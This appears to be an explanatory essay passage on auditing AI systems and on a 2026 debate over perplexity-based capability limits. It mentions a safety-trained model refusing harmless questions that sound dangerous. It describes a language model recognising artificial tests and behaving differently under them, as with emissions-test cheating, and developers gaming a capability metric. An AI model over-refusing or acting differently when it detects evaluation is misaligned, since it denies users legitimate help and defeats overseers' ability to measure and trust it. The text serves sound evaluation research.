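Even a sensitive audit that nobody has used for tuning can miss errors, most importantly those that the target and audit metrics share. The earlier calculation with two human readers can estimate this shared error. The experiment with planted biases may include an example. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, while one trained the same way without the bonus scored 8.5. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the model with the bonus scored 23.7 and the other 33.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge also favoured self-praise. Adding a different kind of measure, such as IFBench, is a partial remedy.

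Quality may also fall in ways that no metric covers, for example when a rubric rewards content but barely penalises errors. Chen and colleagues checked that their methods did not damage general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following. A model trained to resist harmful requests could pass all three checks and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Before tuning, the evaluator can list the qualities that the change might damage and test those too. Open-ended reading of outputs and complaints from users can reveal some of the qualities missing from the list.

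Rare failures are hard to rule out by sampling. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean outputs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or up to 300 failures a day in a service that handles 100,000 requests a day. Deliberately testing unusual or risky inputs makes failures easier to find, but it does not measure how common they are. Developers can also release the system to a small group first and keep checking its outputs after release.

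Strong optimisation can produce outputs unlike those used to validate the audit metric. For example, a judge that agrees with experts on 200-word answers may be unreliable on 2,000-word ones. An evaluator can compare the optimised outputs with the validation set on length, format and target score, and have people grade a sample of the outputs that fall outside the validation set's range. If most of the outputs fall outside it, the earlier validation is weak evidence of the audit's accuracy.

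Finally, a system may behave differently when it is tested. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in some Volkswagen diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. A language model could similarly recognise an artificial task. This is particularly likely with planted shortcuts, because a conveniently placed folder of answers may look like a trap.

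Tests based on real requests are harder for the system to recognise. The evaluator can also mix test cases with ordinary ones and ask the system which are tests. Scoring well above chance would be a warning, but a poor score would not prove that the system treats the two alike, because its answers may be unreliable. Comparing the audit results with a sample of outputs from real use is a more direct check.

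### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

A current dispute shows how hard it is to choose a metric that will still work once people have a reason to manipulate it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity to compare AI models and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large collection of text:

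loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

A token is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better.

Pachocki argues that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction should reveal progress in the underlying ability. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a specified milestone.

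OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, so the score is hard to improve by memorising the test. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed perplexity on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called it their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

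Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it through choices about training and test format, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

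A developer trying to stay within a perplexity-based capability limit would want the model to look worse at predicting text, whereas in most of the earlier examples the incentive was to make the score look better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its ability. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

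A model can also become more capable without any manipulation of its loss. These figures combine approximate pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored below o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that relying more on reinforcement learning to get around a limit on pretraining could be more dangerous than the progress the limit was meant to slow.

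In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' capability did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that pattern also held for the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if a limit gave developers more reason to improve the later stages of training.

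Pachocki also wants other measurements and Kaplan also thinks loss is informative, so the two sides are closer than this disagreement suggests. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models divide text into tokens differently, which also changes the score. An outside evaluator could reduce both problems by testing every model on the same unpublished text and calculating the loss per character instead of per token. Gains from reinforcement learning would still need separate tests.
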